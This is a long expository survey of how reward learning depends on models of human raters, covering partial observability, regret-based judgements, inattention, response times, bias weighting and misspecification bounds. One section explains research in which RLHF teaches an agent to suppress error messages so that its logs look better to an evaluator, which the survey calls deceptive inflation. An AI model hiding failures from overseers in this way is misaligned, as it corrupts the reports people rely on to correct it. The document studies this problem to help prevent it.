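In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tried this joint inference in a much smaller setting. They use "concept alignment" to mean that an AI system represents a situation in the same terms as the person it is learning from. In their example, a woman prefers a bakery but buys her coffee at a fast-food restaurant because she doesn't realise she could reach the bakery through an unlocked building.

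In the simulations, a pink goal and a yellow goal stand among solid blocks, some of which have pale notches that a walker can pass through. One simulated walker prefers pink but doesn't know about the notches. Over three mazes, the walker goes to yellow twice and to pink once, in the maze where pink can be reached without using a notch.

A learner that assumes the walker knows about the notches can consider only two explanations. If she prefers pink, she should have gone to pink all three times, and if she prefers yellow, she should never have gone to pink. The second explanation is wrong about only one maze, so the learner confidently concludes that she prefers yellow. A learner that also considers whether she knows about the notches can find the explanation that fits all three walks, that she prefers pink but doesn't know about them. When the walker did know about the notches, the two learners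 did about equally well.

The researchers then showed walks like these to 100 people and asked them whether each walker realised that the notches were open and whether the walker preferred pink.

| Walker | People who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Doesn't know, prefers pink | 70% |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know, prefers yellow | 98% |

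The 70% is well above chance, so most people did not assume that the walker preferred the goal chosen more often. But the instructions had told them that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. People interpreting others' choices in everyday life aren't given such a short list of possible explanations. The joint learner's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the learner that considered only rewards, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

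Rane and colleagues also bound how much true reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals. The loss is at most γR ÷ (1 − γ)² times the mismatch between the real transition rule and the one in the person's construal, where R is the largest reward. The mismatch reaches its maximum of 2 when a notch is open in the real world but closed in the construal. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the bound is then 180, although no two plans could differ by more than 20 in true reward. The bound is informative only when the mismatch is small, so the simulations are better evidence of the danger.

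The joint learner worked because the researchers knew in advance that the notches were the only thing a walker might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a hand-written list would not be enough.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A rater may miss part of what happened because she was never shown it. When an AI agent searches the web or installs software, the person rating it often sees only a short record of what it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees this record, forms beliefs about what might have happened, and makes Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between runs based on how good she expects them to have been. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns how good each run looks to her and trains the AI system to maximise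 that.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for calculations. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing only the driver is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If CUDA fails, the result is worth −4, or −5 if the agent suppressed the error message. Suppose CUDA installs half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the driver and that it hid a failure. She therefore values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

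| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Suppressing errors is the worse way to install CUDA, but it looks better to the evaluator, so RLHF trains the agent to do it. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to be at least 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA meant a hidden failure.

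Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver. That is worth 1, but she estimates it at −4.4, so RLHF instead trains the agent to attempt the CUDA installation with full logging, which is worth −2.5 on average.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the agent gains approval by making the evaluator overestimate its work more. In the second, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to make her underestimate its work less. They prove that if the record depends only on what happened, and RLHF favours different policies from the true reward function, the policies RLHF favours must show at least one of these problems.

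Modelling what the evaluator believes can fix some of this. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated evaluator, and ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all of them. A version that was given exactly what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log learned the best policy in three.

Two of the three repairs involved an agent installing NumPy, a mathematics package, with an installer that prints nothing when it succeeds. When the evaluator took silence to mean success, ordinary RLHF taught the agent to skip the installation. When she took silence to mean the agent had skipped the installation, the agent learned to print a long log that she didn't want to read. Once the learner accounted for her beliefs, her comparisons determined the true values up to an added constant, and the agent learned to install NumPy quietly. The third repair involved the overly suspicious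 evaluator, whose comparisons did not determine the values, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

The correction failed in the case shown in the table. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's comparisons reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, values of 1 for a normal success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed fit her choices as well as 11 for both. An agent trained on the first pair of values would suppress errors, even though the learner modelled the evaluator perfectly.

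The simulated evaluator's beliefs were also known exactly, but a real evaluator's would not be. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about an evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided her comparisons would determine those values if her beliefs were known exactly. They suggest modelling people's expectations about the features those people care about, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

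Developers could also combine many cheap ratings based on partial records with a few expensive ones based on full records. An evaluator who saw the agent's commands as well as its log could distinguish the two kinds of successful CUDA installation, so her comparisons would show how much she valued each.

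## Human raters comparing two answers: haste, bias and response time

A rater who sees everything that happened can still give a comparison that misleads a reward learner. She may judge by a different standard from the one the learner assumes, overlook a visible difference between the answers, or decide in a hurry. The data include only which option she picked, so a learner that uses one value of β for every rater and question treats the effects of all three as random noise.

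### Reward collected or decisions made

Raters sometimes compare short clips of behaviour, such as two stretches of driving, instead of written answers. The usual human model assumes that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this total the partial return and argue that people are more likely to judge by regret, meaning how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

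In one of their examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another clip shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the partial return, so the usual model predicts that raters will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

Regret also depends on where the clip starts and ends. If every action has a certain result,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

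where V is the most reward the driver could still collect from that position. Suppose each step costs a van 1 point and it starts four steps from its destination, so V(start) is −4. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The van that gets closer ends with V at −2, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The van that drives away ends with V at −6, so its regret is 4. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the van that gets closer.

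Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught the participants to steer a delivery van around a grid, where arriving, driving on each kind of road and hitting a sheep each had a payoff in dollars. The participants then compared pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

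On comparisons held back for testing, the average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave the recorded choice a probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return. Both percentages are low partly because participants could also answer "same", and no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which is good evidence that they consider more than the reward within a clip.

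Reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the other model when the learner had about 90 comparisons or fewer. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But the regret model assumes that raters recognise good decisions, which is unlikely if raters can plan only a few steps ahead.

Comparisons based on partial return can also fail to reveal the purpose of a task. If all the clips are equally long, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which clip has the higher partial return. But it can change the best plan. A van that loses 1 point per step should hurry to its destination, but adding 2 makes it gain 1 point per step, so it should drive around forever. Regret changes when the best plan changes, so comparisons based on regret can distinguish these cases.

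*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner then mistakes the negative of each action's regret for its reward. In the van example, each step towards the destination would score 0 and each step away would score −2. Those scores work well on the map where people compared the clips. They stay the same if a road closes, even though the best move at some corners changes.

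### Training raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a given model of human choice, instead of looking for a model that described those choices better. They taught every participant the same reward function, so that any change in their choices would come from how they applied it. They then tested three interventions: displaying each clip's partial return or regret, training people to calculate one of these, and changing the question participants were asked.

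The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers instead asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret. The last column of the table shows whether a learner that assumed the intended standard reached near-optimal driving more often with these groups' choices than with the control group's.

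| Intervention | Intended standard | People (intervention / control) | Choices moved towards the standard? | Better reward functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
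| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the figures requires the true reward function, so a developer could not do this in practice. Changing the question takes very little effort, but its effects were small and so were the groups. In a further experiment, tunnels sent the van to random places. The researchers wanted people to judge by where the van ended up as well as by what it collected, so they asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question moved choices significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards the standard the researchers wanted.

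The difference between these standards matters less for today's chatbots, because raters usually compare single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when language models carry out longer tasks. A rater comparing two runs of a software agent may prefer the one that ended well or the one that took fewer foolish risks. A developer who asks only which run is better won't know which standard the rater used.

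### When checking isn't worth the effort

Even if raters use the intended standard, they have to find the differences between two answers, and this takes effort. Rational inattention is an economic theory in which people choose how much costly information to take in before deciding. A rater in this theory maximises

average payoff − κ × information

where κ is the price of information, and information measures how closely her choice depends on the evidence in front of her.

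Suppose one of two answers contains an error, each is equally likely to be the flawed one, and picking the sound answer is worth 2 units to the rater. If κ is 1, she does best by checking carefully enough to pick the sound answer 88% of the time. If κ is 4, she does best by checking less and being right 62% of the time.

Now suppose she knows that the longer answer is sound nine times out of ten. Even with κ at 1, checking is no longer worth the effort, so her best strategy is always to pick the longer answer. She is then wrong one time in ten, always because she picked the longer answer, and her choices do not depend on which answer contains the error.

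Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses this theory to motivate a simple human model for comparisons:

log odds of choosing an answer = η + β × true gap

The true gap is how much better the answer would seem to the rater if she had considered everything relevant. The default η covers whatever makes her favour an answer regardless of its quality, such as its length or its position on the screen. Both η and β can vary between questions. The formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions, as Xing acknowledges, so it is best treated as a plausible simplification.

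If β can vary, raters can split almost evenly either because two answers are about equally good or because the raters miss a large difference between them. Suppose one explanation of photosynthesis is 0.1 units better than another, and raters compare them carefully, with β at 1. The log odds are 0.1, so 52.5% of raters choose the better one. In another pair, one answer is 4 units worse because it recommends the wrong dose of a drug, but raters would have to look up the dose to notice, so β is only 0.025. The log odds are still 0.1, and 52.5% of raters again choose the better answer.

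The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, with β fixed at 1, gives a gap of 0.1 in both cases. A chatbot trained on the resulting rewards would receive almost no extra reward for getting the dose right. This matters for safety because the most serious flaws in an answer may be the hardest for raters to detect.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

If β varies between questions, the Bradley-Terry formula can rank answers in the wrong order even when most raters chose correctly on every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and raters notice B's advantage over C much more easily than the other differences. The last three columns of the table are in multiples of a small number ε.

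| Pair | True gap | β | Observed log odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10/3 |
| A over C | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 8/3 |

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The observed log odds break this rule, because A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 5, but A leads C by only 1 instead of 6. If raters see the three pairs equally often and ε is small, the best fit spreads the discrepancy of 5 evenly. It lowers A's lead over B and B's lead over C by 5/3 each, and raises A's lead over C by 5/3. With C's score set to 0, A scores 8/3 and B scores 10/3, so the fit ranks B above A.

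The reversal also occurs when the preferences are fairly strong. With ε at 0.4, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The exact fit gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer shows raters each pair, even if the answers and raters stay the same. If raters compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would follow that comparison more closely. It would lower A's lead over B by only 5/7, and A would stay on top.

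More labels of the same kind would measure the 60%, 60% and 88% more precisely, but the scores would still converge on the wrong order. A larger reward model would not help with the dose question either, because the labels determine only the product of β and the gap. Xing proves that if the defaults can take any value, any set of rewards fits the comparisons perfectly. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but the ambiguity here comes from ordinary features of raters, such as liking long answers and failing to check facts.

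The result is less bleak if there are no defaults. A majority can then never favour the worse answer, because β is never negative. Someone who counted majorities in the example would rank A above B and B above C, but they wouldn't know how far apart the answers were.

They would also need enough labels to see which way each majority leaned. Suppose β is known and we want at most a 5% chance of picking the worse answer. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels if β times the gap is 1, more than 300 if it is 0.1, and more than 32,000 if it is 0.01. Cutting attention by a factor of ten therefore makes each label about a hundred times less useful, and if β is 0, no number of labels is enough.

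This affects which comparisons a developer should ask raters to make. Under the ordinary formula, a label is most informative when raters split evenly, so it makes sense to ask about pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to an even split. But if raters split evenly because nobody noticed the difference, asking more raters to make the same comparison wastes their time.

### Contradictory votes on Chatbot Arena

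Xing looked for such contradictions in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models.

The test measures the cyclic share, the part of the squared log odds that no single set of scores can reproduce. Some contradictions would appear by chance, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these sets and was 4.2% in the real votes. A share this high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

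The Arena votes probably contain contradictions that no set of scores can explain, but the contradictions are small. In the example with A, B and C, the same measure is 31%. No group of three models stood out in the Arena votes, so they provide no evidence of a specific wrong ranking.

It is also unclear whether inattention caused the contradictions, because the votes pool many people and prompts. If programmers supplied most of the votes on one pair of models and poets supplied most of the votes on another, the results could contradict each other even if everyone had read every answer closely. Xing acknowledges this and describes the finding as consistent with the attention model, but not unique evidence for it.

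Scores can be wrong even when the cyclic share is small. Suppose β is 1 everywhere and raters give every confident answer a bonus of 1.5 in log odds, whatever it is compared with. A confident answer that is 1 unit worse than a hesitant one then scores 0.5 higher. The Bradley-Terry formula still fits these votes perfectly, because the bonus adds to an answer's score in the same way as its value does.

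### What response times add

A rater's response time may show whether she was in a hurry. The drift-diffusion model describes a choice as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at 0 and changes by v per unit of time on average, with random noise of a fixed size. The rater picks answer A if the total reaches a, and answer B if it reaches −a. The drift v is how strongly the evidence favours A, and the threshold a is how much evidence she waits for, which is low when she is in a hurry.

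With the noise set to one unit, the model predicts both the choice and the average time:

log odds of choosing A = 2av

average decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh(av) is the hyperbolic tangent of av, which is close to av when av is small and levels off at 1 when av is large. Suppose raters compare two pairs of answers and choose answer A 60% of the time in each pair.

| Pair | Drift v | Threshold a | Share choosing A | Average time |
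|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference, patient raters | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Larger difference, hurried raters | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.25 |

The choices are identical, but the hurried raters take a quarter of the time. A learner can work out each group's drift from its choices and times. It scores each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then divides the average score by the average time to get v ÷ a. This is about 0.197 ÷ 0.987 = 0.2 for the patient raters and 0.197 ÷ 0.247 = 0.8 for the hurried raters. Half the log odds of choosing A gives a × v, which is 0.2 for both groups. Multiplying the two results gives v², so the drift is 0.2 for the patient raters and 0.4 for the hurried raters.

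Response times are also useful when nearly everyone agrees. If a is 1, raters choose A 98.2% of the time when v is 2 and 99.8% of the time when v is 3. Telling these rates apart would take a great many choices, but the average time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. Shen Li and colleagues developed this idea in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). In simulations based on three real datasets, their method learned preferences faster than one that used only choices, and response times helped most on questions where people had strong preferences. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), Ayush Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for reward functions that are weighted sums of features, the error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used. Using response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Both methods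 rely on the drift-diffusion model being roughly right.

Xing tested how much response times reveal by reanalysing an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. They had to pick the bar whose angle was closer to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap, which ranged from 0 to 3 steps in either direction.

People's sensitivity to the gap varied by a factor of six. When one bar was a single step better, the least sensitive person would choose it about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%, according to the fitted curves. A learner that used one β for everybody would badly misjudge how large the gap looked to each person.

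Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. Each choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. The response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, which is far more than the choice gave but still very little compared with the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally likely sizes. A learner would therefore need response times from many comparisons to estimate the gap.

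People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step improvement in its angle. Looking at a bar may have made people choose it, or they may have looked longer at the one they were already going to choose.

These results come from a task that takes about two seconds and involves no personal preference. A rater may need several minutes to read two long answers, and most of that time depends on their length. She may also be interrupted. A developer would have to separate the time she spent deciding from the rest before using the formulas above.

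### Why a flaw nobody notices looks like a tie

Xing suggests that response times could help to distinguish two answers of similar quality from two with a large difference that raters failed to detect. Under the drift-diffusion model, this works only if the raters failed because they hurried. If they never noticed the difference, it added nothing to the evidence they were accumulating, so their response times would look like those for two similar answers.

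The drift can be written as v = s × true gap, where s is how much of the true difference gets into the rater's evidence. The log odds are then 2as × true gap, so Xing's β equals 2as, which combines the rater's patience, a, with her ability to detect the difference, s. Choices and response times together are enough to determine a and v, but not to tell whether a low v comes from a small gap or a small s.

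A true gap of 0.2 with s = 1 gives a drift of 0.2, and so does the wrong drug dose, with a gap of 4 and s = 0.05. In both cases, patient raters (a = 1) choose the better answer 60% of the time and take 0.99 units of time on average. If no rater notices the dose, the drift is 0, and the choices and response times are the same as for two equally good answers.

The flaw may even make raters decide faster. If the answer with the wrong dose sounds more authoritative, the evidence will seem to favour it strongly, so raters will pick it quickly and often. A learner that uses response times would then be more confident that the dangerous answer is better. The tilted bars could not reveal this problem because the difference in their angles was always visible.

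To find hidden flaws, a developer has to change what raters notice. She could give some of them a table of drug doses, or a list of possible errors from another AI system, and ask them to compare the answers again. If the share choosing the correct dose rises from 52% to 95%, raters had been missing the difference. If it stays at 52%, the answers may be close, or the extra help may not have revealed the flaw. Xing similarly argues that, in this model, methods for helping people supervise AI systems are useful only if they raise β on the comparisons that matter.

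### Lowering β when a judge suspects bias

Developers can also give some choices less weight, without changing how the raters work. A noisy rater can still be useful because her mistakes help to show how much better one answer is than the other, as with the biased people Chan and colleagues simulated. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that asking a less rational rater is often more informative for this reason. Their method requires knowing each rater's β in advance and assumes that β stays the same across questions.

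Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The formula is

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With the settings they used for their larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a choice with D at 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with D at 0.5 gets a β of 0.05.

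They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. One typical question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

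For each question, the researchers took one sound answer and one biased answer. They set the labels themselves instead of collecting comparisons from people, so that three out of four favoured the biased answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model gave the sound answer.

| Dataset | Test questions | Before training | Trained with β fixed at 1 | Trained with β set by the judge |
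|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias | 2,900 | 42.4% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| BRU | 21 | about 41% | about 10% | 49.2% |

With β fixed at 1, the language model learned to give the biased answer almost every time. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made little difference, because a constant β cannot change which answer most labels favour. With β set by the judge, the language model did better on CogBias than the untrained model, even though most labels were wrong. Its improvement on BRU was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 21 test questions.

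The method gives very little weight to labels that the judge rates as unreliable. Suppose three labels favour the biased answer, each with a β of 0.05, and one favours the sound answer with a β of 0.95. At the start of training, when both answers have the same score, the biased answer gets a combined push of 0.15 and the sound answer gets 0.95. Labels with low β still push towards the biased answer because the formula is based on the assumption that raters choose the better option at least half the time. The method therefore needs some correct labels, and its accuracy on CogBias fell to 53.5% when five out of six labels favoured the biased answer.

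A further test on BRU shows why the judge has to consider which answer the rater chose. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the language model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with β fixed at 1. Giving such a question less weight reduces the influence of its correct and incorrect labels equally. When β depended on the chosen answer, the model gave the sound answer 54.6% of the time.

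The results depend heavily on the judge. On CogBias, results improved by over 80 percentage points for the biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also tested the judge on 20 examples of each bias with known answers, and reversed its scores for the biases it usually got wrong. With real raters, someone would have to supply these answers.

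The constructed labels make the task much easier than it would be with real comparisons. Every pair contained one sound answer and one with a known kind of bias, so a judge that can tell them apart has nearly solved the problem. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β. A comparison with a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts would show whether the raters' labels added anything. The method would help with the wrong-dose answer only if the judge could detect that the dose was wrong.

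## How wrong the human model can be

No human model in use today is exactly right. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Manu Orsini and colleagues, which found that real people's behaviour differs detectably from behaviour simulated with the standard models. An engineer therefore needs to know whether a mostly accurate human model leads to a mostly accurate reward function. If it does, improving the psychology will gradually improve the reward function. If a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward function, a learner may need an almost perfect model of human choice before anyone can trust its conclusions.

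Some errors are harmless. A learner that assumes twice the true β infers rewards half as large as the true ones, but still ranks the options correctly. The error matters only if the learner has to weigh these rewards against a penalty, or if β varies between questions. Xing showed that such variation can reverse a ranking.

An error in the discount factor is more serious. Suppose a woman discounts by 0.8 per step and chooses a prize worth 1 now over a prize worth 2 in five steps, because the later prize is worth only 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66 to her now. A learner that assumes 0.99 per step infers that the later prize is worth at most 1 ÷ 0.99⁵ = 1.05, but her choice is compatible with any value up to 1 ÷ 0.8⁵ = 3.05. If an assistant uses the learner's estimate to choose for her between this prize and one worth 1.5, both available tomorrow, it will pick the one worth 1.5, which she likes less.

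### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the error in the human model shrinks. They described a reward function by one or more parameters, θ, and measured the inference error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

They measure the error in the human model by its divergence from the person's real behaviour. Take a rater who prefers answer A by 1 unit and picks it 60% of the time, while the learner's model, with β at 1, expects 73%. The divergence is

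0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.73) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.27) = 0.04

and it would be 0 if the model were right.

Their first result applies wherever actions vary continuously, as in turning a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose θ the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible squared distance.

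In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether the person likes low numbers or high ones. The learner sees one action, the number 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and the person likes low numbers except for a tiny interval next to 1, which attracts her very strongly. The interval is so narrow that she rarely picks from it, so her overall behaviour is almost what the learner would expect from someone whose θ is close to 0, but the one recorded action happened to fall there. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

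Their main result is more hopeful. If the person's behaviour and the learner's model are both strongly log-concave, then

average squared error ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The left side is an average over the datasets the person might produce, and the right side is an average over the situations she actually gets into.

Log-concavity means that if we plot the logarithm of the probability that someone chooses vanilla against the reward for chocolate, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least c. Once raising the reward for chocolate has started to make vanilla less likely, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again.

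The bound can be loose. The learner in the rating example infers a gap of 0.41 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.35. If the gap could be anything from −3 to 3, the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight at one end, so c is at most 0.045 and the theorem's bound on the squared error is at least about 1.8. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

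Log-concavity sometimes fails in very simple settings. In one of the paper's examples, a person in the middle of a three-by-three grid can go up, which is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is her best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner that sees her go up can't distinguish a θ of 1 from a θ of 9, so a small error in its model could lead it to infer the wrong one. People often behave like this in everyday life. A resident may attend a planning meeting because she strongly supports or strongly opposes a new road, and stay at home if she doesn't feel strongly either way.

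Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the learner's error about the person's discount factor, or about what she believes her actions will do. But the constants are very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the limit on the divergence is 200, compared with 0.04 for the rater. The divergence therefore disappears as the error approaches zero, but the limit is of little use for errors of a realistic size.

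The experiments are more informative, although the learner inferred only one number in each. In three small grids, it inferred the value of a distant goal. A simulated person could head for that goal past deadly lava, with a 30% chance that each move would go astray, or settle for a nearer place worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. In Lunar Lander, the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who either misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward.

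The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. As the simulated people became more overconfident, both the reward error and the divergence rose faster in one grid than in the other two, so a bias adds more reward error where it changes more of what the person does.

For a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad on one side of the screen. The reward learner began with a model of near-optimal play, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitating network. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model approached the network's behaviour, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the result.

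This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The learner had only one number to infer, so it had few ways to go wrong. Mixing in the network also moved the model straight towards the correct answer, whereas a psychologist who adds one newly discovered bias to a model may not move it closer at all.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the human model leave the learner's conclusions exactly right, given unlimited data. They use two standards. The weaker requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank every policy in the same order.

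| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

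The optimality model treats everything a person does as equally good, so a single mistake can lead to a wrong inference. The Boltzmann model is much less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose A is the best of three lunches for someone, B is the next best and C is the worst, and she picks them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. No value of β produces that pattern from her true preferences, but a Boltzmann learner still concludes correctly that A is best. It also concludes that C is better than B, so it would choose the wrong lunch for her if A sold out.

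An engineer who cares only about the best action therefore doesn't need to know the exact pattern of someone's slips. Systematic biases matter more, because they can make a worse action the most likely one, as with Alice at the door of the doughnut shop. Psychologists can help most by identifying situations where this happens.

Skalse and Abate (2023) also proved that if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition rule, none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that even a small mistake is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would.

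For this they needed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Their measure is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The calculation first removes shaping terms and differences of scale, since neither affects the ranking. If the distance is small, a system that maximises one reward function will lose little reward under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

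If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This matters because published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely. In a small example of how this failure happens, Carla and Dev both discount by a factor of 0.90 per step and can stop at a cafe on the way home. Carla gains 1 when she enters. Dev gains 901 when he enters and loses 1,000 when he leaves one step later, which counts as 900 after discounting. Stopping is therefore worth 1 to each of them, so they behave identically.

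A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers the same reward function for Carla and Dev. But at 0.91, Dev's loss counts as 910, so stopping is worth 1 to Carla and −9 to Dev. At that discount factor, their rankings are opposite and their reward functions are 1 apart, so any reward function the learner infers is at least 0.5 away from one of theirs. A smaller error in the discount factor would not reduce this worst-case distance, because Dev's gain and loss could be larger.

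The problem remains if we judge at the true discount of 0.90. A reward function that subtracts 909 on entering and adds 1,000 on leaving fits the behaviour perfectly with a discount of 0.91, but at 0.90 it makes stopping worth −9.

The same holds for any error about what actions do. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. Suppose a step to the right takes a walker either straight right or to one of the two squares diagonally right, each with equal probability. One walker gets a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally, which also averages 1. The two behave identically on this grid. On a non-slippery grid, where every step goes straight, stepping right is worth 1 to the first walker and −1 to the second. A learner that models the grid as non-slippery infers the same rewards from both walkers' behavior, so it must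 be wrong about at least one of them.

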